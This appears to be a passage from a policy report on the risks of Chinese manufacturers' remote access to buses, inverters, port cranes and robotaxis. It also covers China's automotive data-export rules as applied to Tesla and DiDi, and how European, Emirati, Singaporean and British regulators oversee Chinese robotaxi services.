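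The evidence behind the Reuters report is thin. It comes from two unnamed people who did not identify the manufacturers, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The US Energy Department said that undisclosed functions may not be malicious, but that buyers need to know what their equipment can do. Manufacturers sometimes use one circuit board in several product lines, so a model may contain a radio it never uses. A published teardown that listed model numbers and recorded what the radio transmitted would do much to settle the question.

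The same Reuters article reported that in November 2024 somebody in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters linked this to a commercial dispute between Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American inverter supplier, but could not establish how many inverters stopped working or whether this disrupted any grid.

This inverter shutdown is the only known remote shutdown among the incidents involving buses, cranes and inverters. No public evidence connects it to the Chinese government or to the hidden radios. It shows that a company may use its remote access to customers' equipment for its own business reasons, which is a risk with any manufacturer that keeps such access.

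The size of shutdown that would threaten a grid is easier to estimate. Grid operators in continental Europe hold reserves for the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. If each home inverter delivers 10 kilowatts on a sunny afternoon, 300,000 of them switching off together would use up that reserve. A single manufacturer may have that many in one region, but an attacker would have to reach them all within moments, and the 2024 episode provides no evidence of whether anyone could do so.

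### Firewalls, delays and SIM cards

Ruter chose to keep its Yutong buses and control their connection. The buses have only one route between the outside world and their critical systems, so Ruter could place a barrier there. It now monitors and delays signals to the buses, and it is developing firewalls that leave control with the operator.

A delay stops a sudden command from taking effect across the fleet at once and gives the operator time to try an update on one bus before releasing it to the others, but it also delays urgent security fixes. The operator can learn only a limited amount from a held update because the manufacturer encrypts the update process and protects it as intellectual property, according to Hanne Nettum Breivik of the industry association ITS Norway and Arild Tjomsland, who worked on Lion Cage. In *ITS Norway mener*, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) also correct a popular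 misconception about the test, that an operator can solve the problem by removing the SIM card.

Ruter never demonstrated that. The testers only suggested isolating the whole communication module that contains the card. A bus can also receive signals through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a manufacturer can build a SIM card's function into a chip that is hard to find. Norwegian researchers planned to test the idea in autumn 2026, and the two authors warned in advance that it would not be that simple.

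Even where cutting the connection works, operators lose data that helps them spot failing parts before they break, and transport companies lose the data they use to show passengers where their bus is. Without remote updates, each software fix also requires a visit to the workshop.

In Singapore, authorized staff must update public buses on site with a physical cable, the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament in January 2026, according to RSIS (2026). The authorities also had independent technical assessments under way, rather than relying on the manufacturers' assurances that the buses could not receive remote commands. Singapore has continued to buy buses, awarding a group that includes Yutong a contract worth about S$43.9 million for 100 electric buses, due to enter service from late 2026. Requiring a cable blocks commands sent from abroad, but it does not reveal a flaw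 that the manufacturer has hidden in the update itself.

### Keys held by the buyer

Buses and inverters normally require only the manufacturer's signature to install an update. A stricter design would also require the operator's signature, so the manufacturer could still write the software but could not change a machine alone. Ruter's delay offers weaker protection because it is applied before traffic reaches the bus and works only while all traffic passes through that point.

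The manufacturer has to build the second check into the machine, so a buyer needs to demand it before signing the contract. The operator then has to guard its own key and employ people who can judge an update, or it will sign every update it receives. Small bus companies and homeowners with solar panels are unlikely to manage this, though a national testing body could do it for them.

In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that bars manufacturers from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep the equipment if they put local control in place. Home systems fall below the threshold, although in large numbers they also affect the grid.

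### What buying elsewhere costs

In August 2025, 420 of the 613 electric buses in Movia's daily service were Chinese, and Movia expected the Chinese share to reach 80 percent by the summer of 2027. Its operators choose Chinese buses because they are cheaper, come with better battery warranties and arrive on time. Late deliveries of European buses in 2024 led to fines of more than 5 million kroner for the affected operators.

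Movia estimated that using European buses would raise operator costs by 2.2 to 4.5 percent. The whole network cost 3.4 billion kroner to operate in 2024, so the increase would be about 75 to 153 million kroner a year. EconoTimes reports a lower figure, 13 to 26 million for future tenders, presumably because tenders cover only part of the network at a time. The increase would be noticeable but bearable.

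The length of the contracts is a larger obstacle. Movia's contracts last up to 14 years, with some running until 2041, and it cannot require operators to replace their buses partway through. If purchases of Chinese buses stopped, the existing ones would stay on the road, still connected to their manufacturer, much as police forces keep their existing DJI drones under the FCC's restrictions.

Norway's proposed exemption may lead to higher emissions, because it would let a county buy diesel buses from a friendly country if electric ones from such countries were unavailable or much more expensive. The ministry stressed that a Chinese diesel bus would not solve the remote access problem, because it can have the same remote connection as an electric one. Officials said the extra costs were hard to estimate and asked the counties for figures.

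Ports may have few alternatives to Chinese cranes. Deliveries in 2025 again showed that the industry depends heavily on Chinese manufacturers and cannot easily change this, according to van der Poel (2026) in *STS 2025 order book & trends*. Ports also keep cranes for decades, so securing existing cranes will matter more for years than any rule about new orders.

Norway's preference for a mix of suppliers is a cheaper form of protection than a ban, since an attack on one manufacturer would leave other manufacturers' buses running. But buses from different manufacturers can fail together if they use the same modem or update platform, and a buyer who counts only manufacturers will miss this risk.

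## China's data rules for Tesla and DiDi

Chinese officials describe the danger of American cars in much the same terms as others use for the Chinese machines that Norwegian bus operators and American police forces rely on. China's Standardization Administration wrote in 2023 that foreign-brand cars had brought "potential and incalculable security risks" to national security and the country's geographic data. *Smartphones on wheels* (Uznańska, 2025), a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, translates the passage. Officials in Shenzhen, a major testing ground for self-driving cars, have also warned that attackers could take over connected vehicles.

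China responded mainly with data localization, which legally requires companies to store certain data inside the country or get approval before sending it abroad. Tesla accepted the rules and kept selling cars. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, faced a national security review days after it listed its shares in New York.

### What China counts as important data

The basic rules for cars are a set of provisions that took effect on October 1, 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021). They cover every organization that handles car data in China, including manufacturers, software suppliers and ride services, whoever owns it. The strictest duties apply to "important data", which could endanger national security or the public interest if someone leaked it or tampered with it. The unofficial English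 text in Shunlongwei's *Five departments jointly issued “Several Regulations on Automobile Data Security Management (Trial)* (2022) lists these examples:

- geographic, pedestrian and traffic data from around military zones, defense companies and government offices at county level or above
- traffic and logistics data that reflect how the economy is running
- operating data from the vehicle charging network
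- video and images from outside the car that contain faces or license plates
- personal information about more than 100,000 people

A company must store such data in China. If it has a real business need to send some abroad, it must first pass a security assessment that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, organizes with other departments.

The fourth item covers most of what a fleet records, because almost any clip from a city street shows a face or a license plate. The provisions encourage companies to process data inside the car, collect nothing by default and anonymize what they keep. Blurring faces protects pedestrians' privacy, but the clip still shows the street, which raises a separate problem under Chinese law.

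### Street scans and state secrets

Chinese officials treat a connected car's recording of its surroundings as surveying and mapping, an activity that needs a license. China's foreign investment rules bar foreign companies from the most sensitive mapping work, including making electronic navigation maps, so a foreign carmaker has to work with a licensed Chinese firm.

Some of the results are state secrets. According to the standards document that Uznańska translates, this applies to images, 3D models and similar measurements from outside military zones if they cover a continuous area of more than 25 square kilometers (a square five kilometers on each side) and are accurate enough. Horizontal accuracy of ten meters is sufficient, and a self-driving car needs far better accuracy than that to stay in its lane. A few cars recording every street in one urban district could therefore produce a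 state secret in the course of ordinary work.

China published two mandatory standards in September 2026 on how cars may sense and process location data, and they take effect in October 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a dated list of the country's rules. The industry ministry is consulting until December 19 on another mandatory standard, on vehicle data security.

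### The 2026 export guidelines

The 2021 categories were too broad to work well. *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, explains that some were defined only by the kind of data, with no thresholds and no link to how a company used it. Companies struggled to export data lawfully even when they had a good reason to and the data had little to do with national security. European carmakers had the same complaint.

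On February 3, 2026, eight Chinese government bodies published guidelines on cross-border transfers of automotive data that identify 27 categories and 51 types of important data (Cheng 2026, *China unveils new auto data transfer rules*). The guidelines' thresholds apply to each calendar year, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*.

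| What the company sends abroad | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Pass a security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information about 10,000 people or more | Pass a security assessment |
| Other personal information about 1 million people or more | Pass a security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information about fewer than 10,000 people | Sign a standard contract or get certified |
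| Other personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people | Sign a standard contract or get certified |
| Other personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | Generally none of these |

The 2021 provisions treat a vehicle's movements as sensitive personal information. Tesla sold 389,905 cars in China in the first ten months of 2026, so sending the trip records of even 3 percent of those buyers abroad would require an assessment.

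Under the guidelines, data stored in China counts as exported if someone abroad can open it. If an engineer in California can open a recording stored in Shanghai, for example, the company has made a cross-border transfer. Access from abroad is a better test than the server's location, which was all that testers could establish about some of the connections DJI's drones made.

Companies that send car data directly abroad must keep a complete copy of the outgoing network traffic for a week and logs of it for at least three years, so inspectors can check what left the country without relying on the company's word. Before applying for the security assessment for maps, images or other geographic data, a company must also get the approvals that mapping law requires.

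The guidelines narrow the rules but do not exempt foreign carmakers. China Briefing's *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* warns that these companies very probably still handle important data because of how they now develop cars and self-driving systems.

### Tesla's path to acceptance

In March 2021 news organizations reported that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its sites over fears about their cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. Tesla drivers also faced informal restrictions near government buildings, at certain airports, on some motorways and around events attended by senior Communist Party leaders, Uznańska writes. These restrictions applied to all Teslas, regardless of what a particular car had recorded.

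Tesla announced a Chinese data center that May and completed it in Shanghai in October, according to 智通财经's *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026). The company could then store its cars' data locally, as the new provisions required.

In April 2024, while Musk was visiting Beijing, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built cars had passed its data security tests. The association, an industry body, ran the tests with China's national computer emergency response team. One test checks whether a car anonymizes the faces and license plates its cameras capture, and requires a detection rate of at least 90 percent. China makes access to certain areas conditional on this certification, so Tesla now had a way to overcome restrictions that previously had no published criteria.

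Certification gave officials a specific question to answer about each car model, whereas the US drone listing gives DJI no comparable test. But the announcement coincided with Musk's visit, which suggests that diplomacy influenced it, and the anonymization test covers only the data the cars record and keep.

Tesla also needed maps, and press reports in April 2024 said that the Chinese technology company Baidu would provide mapping and navigation for Tesla's driver assistance and let Tesla collect data on public roads under Baidu's mapping license. Such an arrangement gives a Chinese firm a legal role in what Tesla's cars record, similar to the role of the security officer the US government placed inside TuSimple.

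### Training without the video or the chips

Tesla's driving software learns from video of real roads, and Chinese roads have their own signs, bus lanes and traffic habits. In January 2025 Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send its training video abroad, and that the US government would not let it train the software in China. US export controls restricted the advanced AI chips used for such training, so Tesla's best computers were in the US, where it could not send the video.

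Musk said Tesla was getting around this with simulation and publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets. Such videos can teach a system what a sign looks like, but they are less useful for rare events. A carmaker learns most from moments when its own cars nearly made a mistake, and Tesla's recordings of those moments were in Shanghai. Chinese competitors could train on their own recordings in China, though US chip controls affected them too.

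Tesla has kept some capacity in China. According to Lambert (2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*), the company denied in August that it had shut its Shanghai data center for the driving software, and it reported the rumor to the police.

### Where approval stands

Tesla first released a limited city-driving feature in China in February 2025. It could follow a route through intersections and respond to traffic signals, but it needed constant supervision, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla soon suspended the rollout pending approval. Also in February, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice tightening control over driver assistance and over-the-air updates (CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*).

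Musk then predicted full approval several times, but each date passed without it. In May 2026 Tesla listed China among the markets for its supervised system, but according to sources in *Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China* (Ma, 2026), the complete version still had no official approval.

On December 4, 2026, Tesla began sending Chinese owners an over-the-air upgrade to its driver-assistance software. The software, which Tesla calls Tesla Assisted Driving in China after regulators asked for a new name, can now handle city intersections, pedestrians and cyclists, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). Only cars with Tesla's newer computer qualify, and the driver must supervise throughout. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) notes that the release does not show that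 regulators have granted broader approval. Musk said the day before the release that full approval would probably come in December.

Whatever the officials' motive, the delay protected domestic carmakers. While Tesla waited, BYD and brands backed by Huawei extended their assisted driving to city streets, and Tesla's sales in China fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, against a 4.7 percent fall for electric vehicles overall. Localization rules alone cannot explain such a long delay, since Tesla had its local data center in 2021. Regulators also had ordinary safety reasons for caution, and AsiaOne notes that Reuters found Tesla had exaggerated its system's safety statistics.

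### DiDi, a Chinese company under a foreign-access review

DiDi raised $4.4 billion in a New York listing at the end of June 2021. It listed despite opposition from Chinese authorities, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China imposes 1.5 trillion won fine on Didi Chuxing*. Two days later, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, and app stores in China removed 26 of the company's apps that month. Existing users could keep riding, but new users could not sign up.

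On July 21, 2022, the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was about 20 times the largest penalty CFIUS has imposed. DiDi had already left the New York Stock Exchange, less than a year after listing there. Its apps returned to Chinese stores in early 2023.

The regulator's published findings are mostly about privacy. Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity China* lists 16 violations in eight groups, the first being the illegal collection of screenshots from users' phone albums. The violations went back to June 2015, six years before DiDi's foreign listing, and would have been illegal even without it. The regulator also said that DiDi's data processing had seriously affected national security. DW's *China fines Didi $1.2 billion* (2022) quotes it as saying that the processing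 had created "serious security risks" to key information infrastructure. The regulator kept the details of the national security finding secret, so outsiders cannot judge it.

DiDi had said soon after the listing that it stored its Chinese users' data on servers in China and could not have passed it to the United States. If so, the company was already storing data as localization rules require. The government's concern was who could pressure a company that held the data. A company listed in New York is subject to US securities regulators and courts, and since 2020 foreign companies have risked removal from US exchanges under US law if American inspectors cannot examine their auditors. Chinese officials therefore had reason to ask which of DiDi's trip records a foreign authority could demand.

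Foreign ownership by itself had not prompted a public review. Before the listing, Japan's SoftBank held about a fifth of DiDi and Uber held roughly an eighth. Under a CFIUS-style test of foreign stakes, both investors would have faced close scrutiny years earlier. China acted when the listing placed DiDi under a foreign legal system, while the person running the company was Chinese.

China later extended its cybersecurity reviews to companies listing abroad. In 2021, the review measures mainly covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. That November, a draft regulation proposed requiring a security assessment before any company with data on more than 1 million people could list abroad, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. From February 2022, revised measures made a review compulsory for online platforms that held data on that many people and wanted to list abroad. The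 measures cite the risk that foreign governments could influence, control or misuse a company's data after a listing.

The order of events supports the view that Beijing punished DiDi mainly for defying officials who had asked it to wait. The privacy violations had continued for six years without a comparable penalty, and the review came within days of the listing. Beijing may also have been concerned about foreign access to data. It turned that concern into a general rule that applied to other companies, which suggests that it was more than a pretext.

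### Remote management as a safety rule

China also requires vehicle connectivity that US officials regard as a danger. On June 27, 2026, it approved GB 47955-2026, a mandatory safety standard for cars with driver assistance. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that from January 2027, newly approved models with driver-assistance systems must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70 percent of new passenger cars in China have these driver-assistance systems.

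The scope of "remote management" is unclear. The ministry's announcement, carried in full by 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), mentions data recording and the manufacturer's safety duties but not remote management. The 2025 consultation draft, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), has a chapter on disabling the system. One plausible reading is that a manufacturer must be able to switch off faulty driver assistance remotely, a much narrower power than controlling the car. Under the draft, driver assistance cannot start unless its data recorder is working.

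The United States and China each accept connected cars when their own companies run them. In May 2026 more than 100 members of Congress told President Trump that every vehicle on American roads was "a mobile data collection platform". They would probably see a Chinese standard that guarantees a link between car and manufacturer as confirming the case for a ban. Chinese regulators want that link because it lets them reconstruct a crash and lets the manufacturer deal with a fault before it causes another one. But one Chinese standards body treats the sensors and connections in foreign brands' cars as a threat.

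Uznańska suggests that European governments should cite Beijing's own reasoning when they restrict Chinese cars. Chinese diplomats would find it hard to dismiss that reasoning as protectionism. But a Chinese official's warning about Tesla is evidence only of what connected cars can do, not of whether a Chinese manufacturer would misuse its access abroad.

China allows foreign software in cars but controls the data that leaves them, so Tesla could keep selling cars there under conditions. Polestar, by contrast, has to stop selling new models in the United States because the connected-vehicle rule there bans certain foreign software from cars.

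### Why localization leaves remote control open

The 2021 provisions and the 2026 guidelines govern data leaving China. They don't restrict the commands or updates that a foreign manufacturer sends to cars inside the country, or require the manufacturer to keep its signing keys there. If Tesla's headquarters can approve an update for Chinese cars, it could in principle disable those cars even if all their recordings stay in Shanghai.

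Localization makes some misuse harder. Picking out one official's car and stopping it requires knowing where the car is, and a foreign employee who looks this up is exporting data. A command to stop every car doesn't require location data. Beijing's free-trade zone comes closest to treating commands as sensitive. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) counts data about remote control, such as remote starting and door unlocking, as important data. But this too restricts only the export of information about commands, not the ability to send them.

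China regulates software updates through separate rules. Mandatory standards on cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new vehicle types since July 2026, and the 2025 notice lets regulators supervise updates that change how a car drives. A draft revision of the traffic safety law would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an automated driving system that poses a risk. These powers work on a company that wants to stay in the market, as Tesla's suspended release shows, but they would do little against an owner willing to break the law in a crisis.

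Requiring a body inside China to add a second signature to updates would close that gap, as a similar rule would for Ruter's buses in Oslo. It would also let the Chinese state veto security fixes, and data localization already gives the state legal power to obtain foreign cars' recordings. This system protects Chinese drivers from foreign governments but gives them little protection from their own.

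## Chinese robotaxi companies in Europe, the Gulf and Asia

Chinese companies have begun to run driverless taxis in cities in Europe, the Gulf and Asia. These cities now face the same gap that China has with Tesla, since China restricts the data that Tesla's cars may send abroad but not the commands that Tesla may send to them. The US connected-vehicle rule keeps Chinese-controlled robotaxi services out of the United States. On December 3, 2026, members of both houses of Congress announced that they had agreed on legislation to ban Chinese vehicles, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai are expanding outside the United States, usually with a local company that looks after the cars and often through the Uber or Lyft app.

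### Where the cars run

| Company | Place | Stage in late 2026 | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Dubai | Commercial driverless rides | Uber, New Horizon |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Abu Dhabi | Driverless fleet, expanding in November 2025 | AutoGo |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | London | Road tests | Lyft, Uber |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | Hong Kong | Driverless tests on the airport island | None named |
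| WeRide | Abu Dhabi and Dubai | Robotaxi services | Uber |
| WeRide | Canton of Zurich | Robotaxi service | Swiss Federal Railways |
| WeRide | Singapore | Robotaxi service | Grab |
| WeRide | Madrid | Licensed tests and mapping | Uber, AVOMO |
| Pony.ai | Zagreb | Public service, plus a driverless trial for invited riders | Uber, Verne |
| Pony.ai | Manchester | Road tests | Uber |

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis worldwide at the end of October. About 600 were in the Middle East, up from 400 three months earlier, according to WeRide's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). More than 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue that quarter came from abroad.

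Uber riders in Dubai's Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim districts have been able to get a fully driverless Apollo Go car since August (Gokulan, 2026, *No driver, no problem?*). New Horizon, a luxury transport company, operates the cars, according to the Emirati news site 24. By November Baidu said it had doubled its Dubai fleet, though *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) does not give the fleet's size.

Europe is at an earlier stage. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September (*内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Its Zagreb cars drove just over 200,000 kilometers between April 8 and the end of October, or about 970 a day, a distance five busy taxis could cover. Pony.ai and Uber plan more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities. 杨 writes in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (2026) that Uber and other partners have committed to over 4,000 vehicles in total, but Pony.ai's filing describes those vehicles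 as still under negotiation.

A fourth Chinese company, Momenta, opened a free trial service with Uber in northern Munich on November 18. Baidu and Lyft's Freenow started testing in the London borough of Brent in July with safety operators in the cars, and hope to carry the public from 2027 (Telecompaper, *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*).

### Who controls what in Madrid

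In the Madrid partnership, WeRide supplies the driving technology, Uber brings the riders and AVOMO runs the local fleet (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). According to WeRide's results, the company concentrates on driving technology and remote support abroad, while local partners pay for the fleet and handle other operations.

| Part of the service | Who controls it | What the companies have left open |
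|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | AVOMO runs them day to day | Who owns them |
| Driving software | WeRide | Whether anyone in Spain can inspect it |
| Remote assistance | WeRide, under its usual model abroad | Which country the staff work in |
| Maps | Probably WeRide, which reported the start of mapping | Where it stores them |
| Passenger data | Uber, at least for bookings | Who keeps video from inside and outside the car |
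| Updates | Almost certainly WeRide, as the software's author | Whether AVOMO or a regulator can hold one back |

AVOMO has some real control because it can keep the cars in the depot. But it can do this only after it notices something wrong, and it cannot repair or rewrite the software, while WeRide can remotely change how every car drives.

Remote assistance matters as much as updates. When a robotaxi cannot get past a blocked street on its own, an employee elsewhere watches live video from its cameras and approves a way around, which gives the employee some influence over the car. If the employee is in Guangzhou and the car is in Madrid, video of the street leaves Europe.

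In September 2026 Spain's traffic authority, the DGT, issued the licence for this service jointly to WeRide, Uber and AVOMO. WeRide calls it Spain's first operating licence for a passenger vehicle at this level of automation, but describes it as authorizing tests of its GXR van on public roads. WeRide next wants to start a paid service by the end of 2026.

Other partnerships split the work similarly. In London, Lyft will run the ride marketplace and daily operations while Baidu supplies its RT6 cars and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Pony.ai's partners buy the cars and pay it licence fees for as long as the cars run. A city could see that such a fleet has local owners and staff but miss that the cars stop being useful if one supplier withdraws.

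### What the European Union asks for

Momenta needed a permit from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The permit lets it test nationwide without asking each city for permission. A trained safety officer rides on every trip. The cars record faces, license plates and locations, so the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits what the company may send to China (Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026)).

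German law requires regular driverless services to have a human "technical supervisor" who can switch off a car's driving system from outside the vehicle. This safety rule requires a capability that worries security officials, so it becomes more important who employs the supervisor, and where.

Investment screening barely applies to these arrangements. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a revised law that requires every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence. But a supply partnership like Madrid's does not require WeRide to buy a European company, so a screening office would have nothing to review. The office could review a purchase of AVOMO, even though buying it would give WeRide less power over the cars than it already has through the software.

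The European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act fits these companies better than ownership review does. It would let the EU identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and restrict suppliers linked to them in 18 critical sectors. Officials said it could cover connected and automated vehicles. Like the US supply-chain authority, it would apply based on a supplier's home country, whether or not the supplier owns anything in Europe.

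Some politicians want earlier action on particular companies. In November, 14 of the European Parliament's 720 members asked the Commission to assess whether cars from BYD, China's largest electric car maker, threaten security and whether restrictions should follow (Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026)).

### Britain's divided permits

The British government alone decides who may test driverless cars in London, but it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to issue permits to carry passengers. The authority has promised guidance on how it will decide but has not given a date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee set out its own criteria under six headings: the Mayor's transport strategy, road danger,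 congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and the emergency services. None is about foreign control or software updates. That is reasonable for a city body, but leaves those questions to national ministers.

*China and the UK economy* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, criticized the government for "reactivity, inconsistency, and opacity". One of its examples was the decision to bar wind turbines from the Chinese maker Ming Yang after years of negotiations and without an explanation. The committee wants tighter rules on data traffic between connected vehicles in Britain and foreign entities, a ban on high-risk connected technology in critical infrastructure, and stronger powers to keep foreign ownership of strategic assets under continuous review. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 already requires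 approval when an investor's stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors passes 25 percent. Like CFIUS, though, the officials who apply the act look mainly at acquisitions.

Ordinary Chinese cars are a much larger exposure than robotaxis for now. Britons registered 140,000 Chinese vehicles between January and early June 2026, the chair said at a hearing of the Business and Trade Committee (2026).

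### The Emirates and Singapore

Officials in the United Arab Emirates both promote and regulate robotaxis. Dubai wants a quarter of all trips to be autonomous by 2030, and its Roads and Transport Authority recruits operators as well as licensing them. The Emirati authorities have published little about where operators must keep recordings or who must approve software updates. Some local control exists in practice, because Emirati companies run Baidu's cars in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and Baidu opened an operations and control center in Dubai in January 2026. A local control room helps officials reach someone in a crisis, but it doesn't determine who can change the cars' software.

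Singapore is more cautious about the same technology. In 2025, its Land Transport Authority chose Grab with WeRide, and the taxi group ComfortDelGro with Pony.ai, to run services in the Punggol district. Companies testing driverless cars in Singapore must have authorization, insurance and a data recorder in each car. The country's Significant Investments Review Act of 2024 covers both domestic and foreign buyers of designated companies, so a buyer's nationality does not decide whether a review takes place.

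Singapore's rule that bus software be updated only by cable would be harder to apply to robotaxis, because their makers update the driving software often and their remote helpers need a live connection. A regulator could still allow the connection to carry remote assistance but not new software.

### Cars at the gates of military bases

Several armed forces have responded to the data risk by keeping Chinese-made cars away. In February 2026 Poland's military barred them from its protected sites because their sensors could collect sensitive information. It also told personnel not to connect work phones to them. Cars made elsewhere that can record position, images or sound may enter if the driver switches those functions off and takes further precautions.

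Israel's army reportedly began taking back several hundred Chinese-made cars from its officers in late 2025 because of concerns that cameras, microphones and onboard communications could leak information. British newspapers reported in April 2025 that staff at RAF Wyton, an air force base that houses intelligence units, had to park electric cars with Chinese parts some distance away.

None of these forces published evidence that a car had spied on them, but banning the cars from bases makes sense even without it, because the ban is a small burden and the information inside is valuable. China's military reasoned the same way when it barred Teslas. Of these measures, Poland's treatment of other vehicles matches the risk most closely, since an American or German car with cameras can film a base too.

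A military base's gate does little to prevent observation once robotaxis serve the road outside. A private car passes occasionally, but a fleet may pass hundreds of times a day and record who comes and goes. Officials could exclude those streets from the service area.

### The argument for letting them in

Europe has few alternatives to Chinese robotaxi companies. Waymo, the American market leader, does not plan to open to the public in Munich until late 2027, according to Gasgoo. A city that turns away Chinese companies may therefore wait longer for robotaxis and then have a single foreign supplier. Competition would also hold down fares and licence fees.

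Gasgoo also cites Germany's driver shortage as a reason to adopt robotaxis. The country lacks about 20,000 bus drivers, and another 40,000 people in driving jobs in its public transit sector are expected to retire by 2030. Robotaxis could fill only part of this gap, because each carries a few passengers while a bus carries dozens. They could replace some lightly used evening routes but not a rush-hour line.

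British ministers also have a trade reason to avoid a ban, which would invite retaliation against Britain's vehicle exports to China. Sir Chris Bryant, a trade minister, told a House of Commons committee that China was Britain's third-biggest export market for vehicles and that a deal with China on cars was "really important".

No one has shown that a Chinese manufacturer has sabotaged a vehicle abroad. Supporters of admitting Chinese robotaxis can fairly argue that regulators license many dangerous things if the operator accepts inspection, and that a city has more influence over a robotaxi whose permit it can revoke than over a private car already sold.

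The permit also lets a city start with a strong safeguard, a safety officer in the car who can brake and steer, which limits the harm a hostile command can do. Robotaxis already run without an officer in Dubai and in Pony.ai's trial in Zagreb, so they lack this protection.

### The argument against

The strongest objection is that an authority approves one version of the software and the public rides in a later one. Under the United Nations rules on software updates that European countries apply, a manufacturer must tell the approval authority when an update affects an approved feature, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does. An honest company will usually judge correctly, but the procedure does not protect against a company acting under orders.

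Central training adds to the problem. Baidu uses a simulation model called Apollo World to train its fleet for worldwide deployment, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), and Pony.ai describes its own PonyWorld as the key to expanding quickly at home and abroad. This is good engineering, but it means one bad version could reach Dubai, Zagreb and London, and having a different local partner than its neighbor would give a city little protection.

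A transport authority depends more on its robotaxi supplier as the fleet grows, and even a supplier that isn't hostile can cause trouble by running out of money. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) reports that WeRide's cash and similar holdings fell from 7.13 billion yuan to 4.66 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace the money would last about 17 months. The company's finance chief says it will last more than four years, which is closer to what the quarterly loss of 310 million yuan implies. An authority that plans around these cars should want the right to keep running them if the supplier fails, including access to the software.

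Alessandro Arduino of King's College London told PoliticsHome that data on movement and city layouts is useful for forecasting and strategic analysis as well as for training AI. A government might therefore want the recordings robotaxis make, though this isn't evidence that any government has obtained them.

### Who checks

Some conditions are easy to verify. For example, anyone who books a ride in Munich can see whether the car has a safety officer. Insurers have their own money at stake when they assess accident risk, and Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. But those policies cover crashes, and the companies' figures come mostly from Chinese roads. The London Assembly's committee had a similar doubt about operators' safety claims, which rest on studies in American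 cities.

Conditions on data are harder to verify. The best-documented European case involves TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined it €530 million, largely because employees in China could open European users' data without adequate protection. The inquiry had begun in 2021. TikTok told the regulator that it had not stored European data on servers in China, then admitted near the end of the inquiry that it had stored some there. The same data protection rules apply to Momenta in Munich and WeRide in Madrid.

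Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of Ruter's bus test for a Chinese robotaxi. It would be practical to require one before the safety officer is removed. A licensing authority could record all data traffic to and from a few cars for several months, as OnDefend did with DJI's drones, and compare the software in cars on the road with the version it approved. It could also ask AVOMO or Lyft to refuse an update and see whether the car installs it anyway.

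## Whether foreign ownership is a good measure of the danger

US officials restricted TuSimple, Polestar and DJI because of who owned or backed them. These restrictions make sense if ownership predicts danger better than other facts about a company, such as how many machines it controls or how carefully it writes software. Officials worry most that someone could stop a whole fleet at once or that a supplier could hide a flaw in the software. Researchers have studied both dangers, and several robotaxi fleets have stopped by accident.

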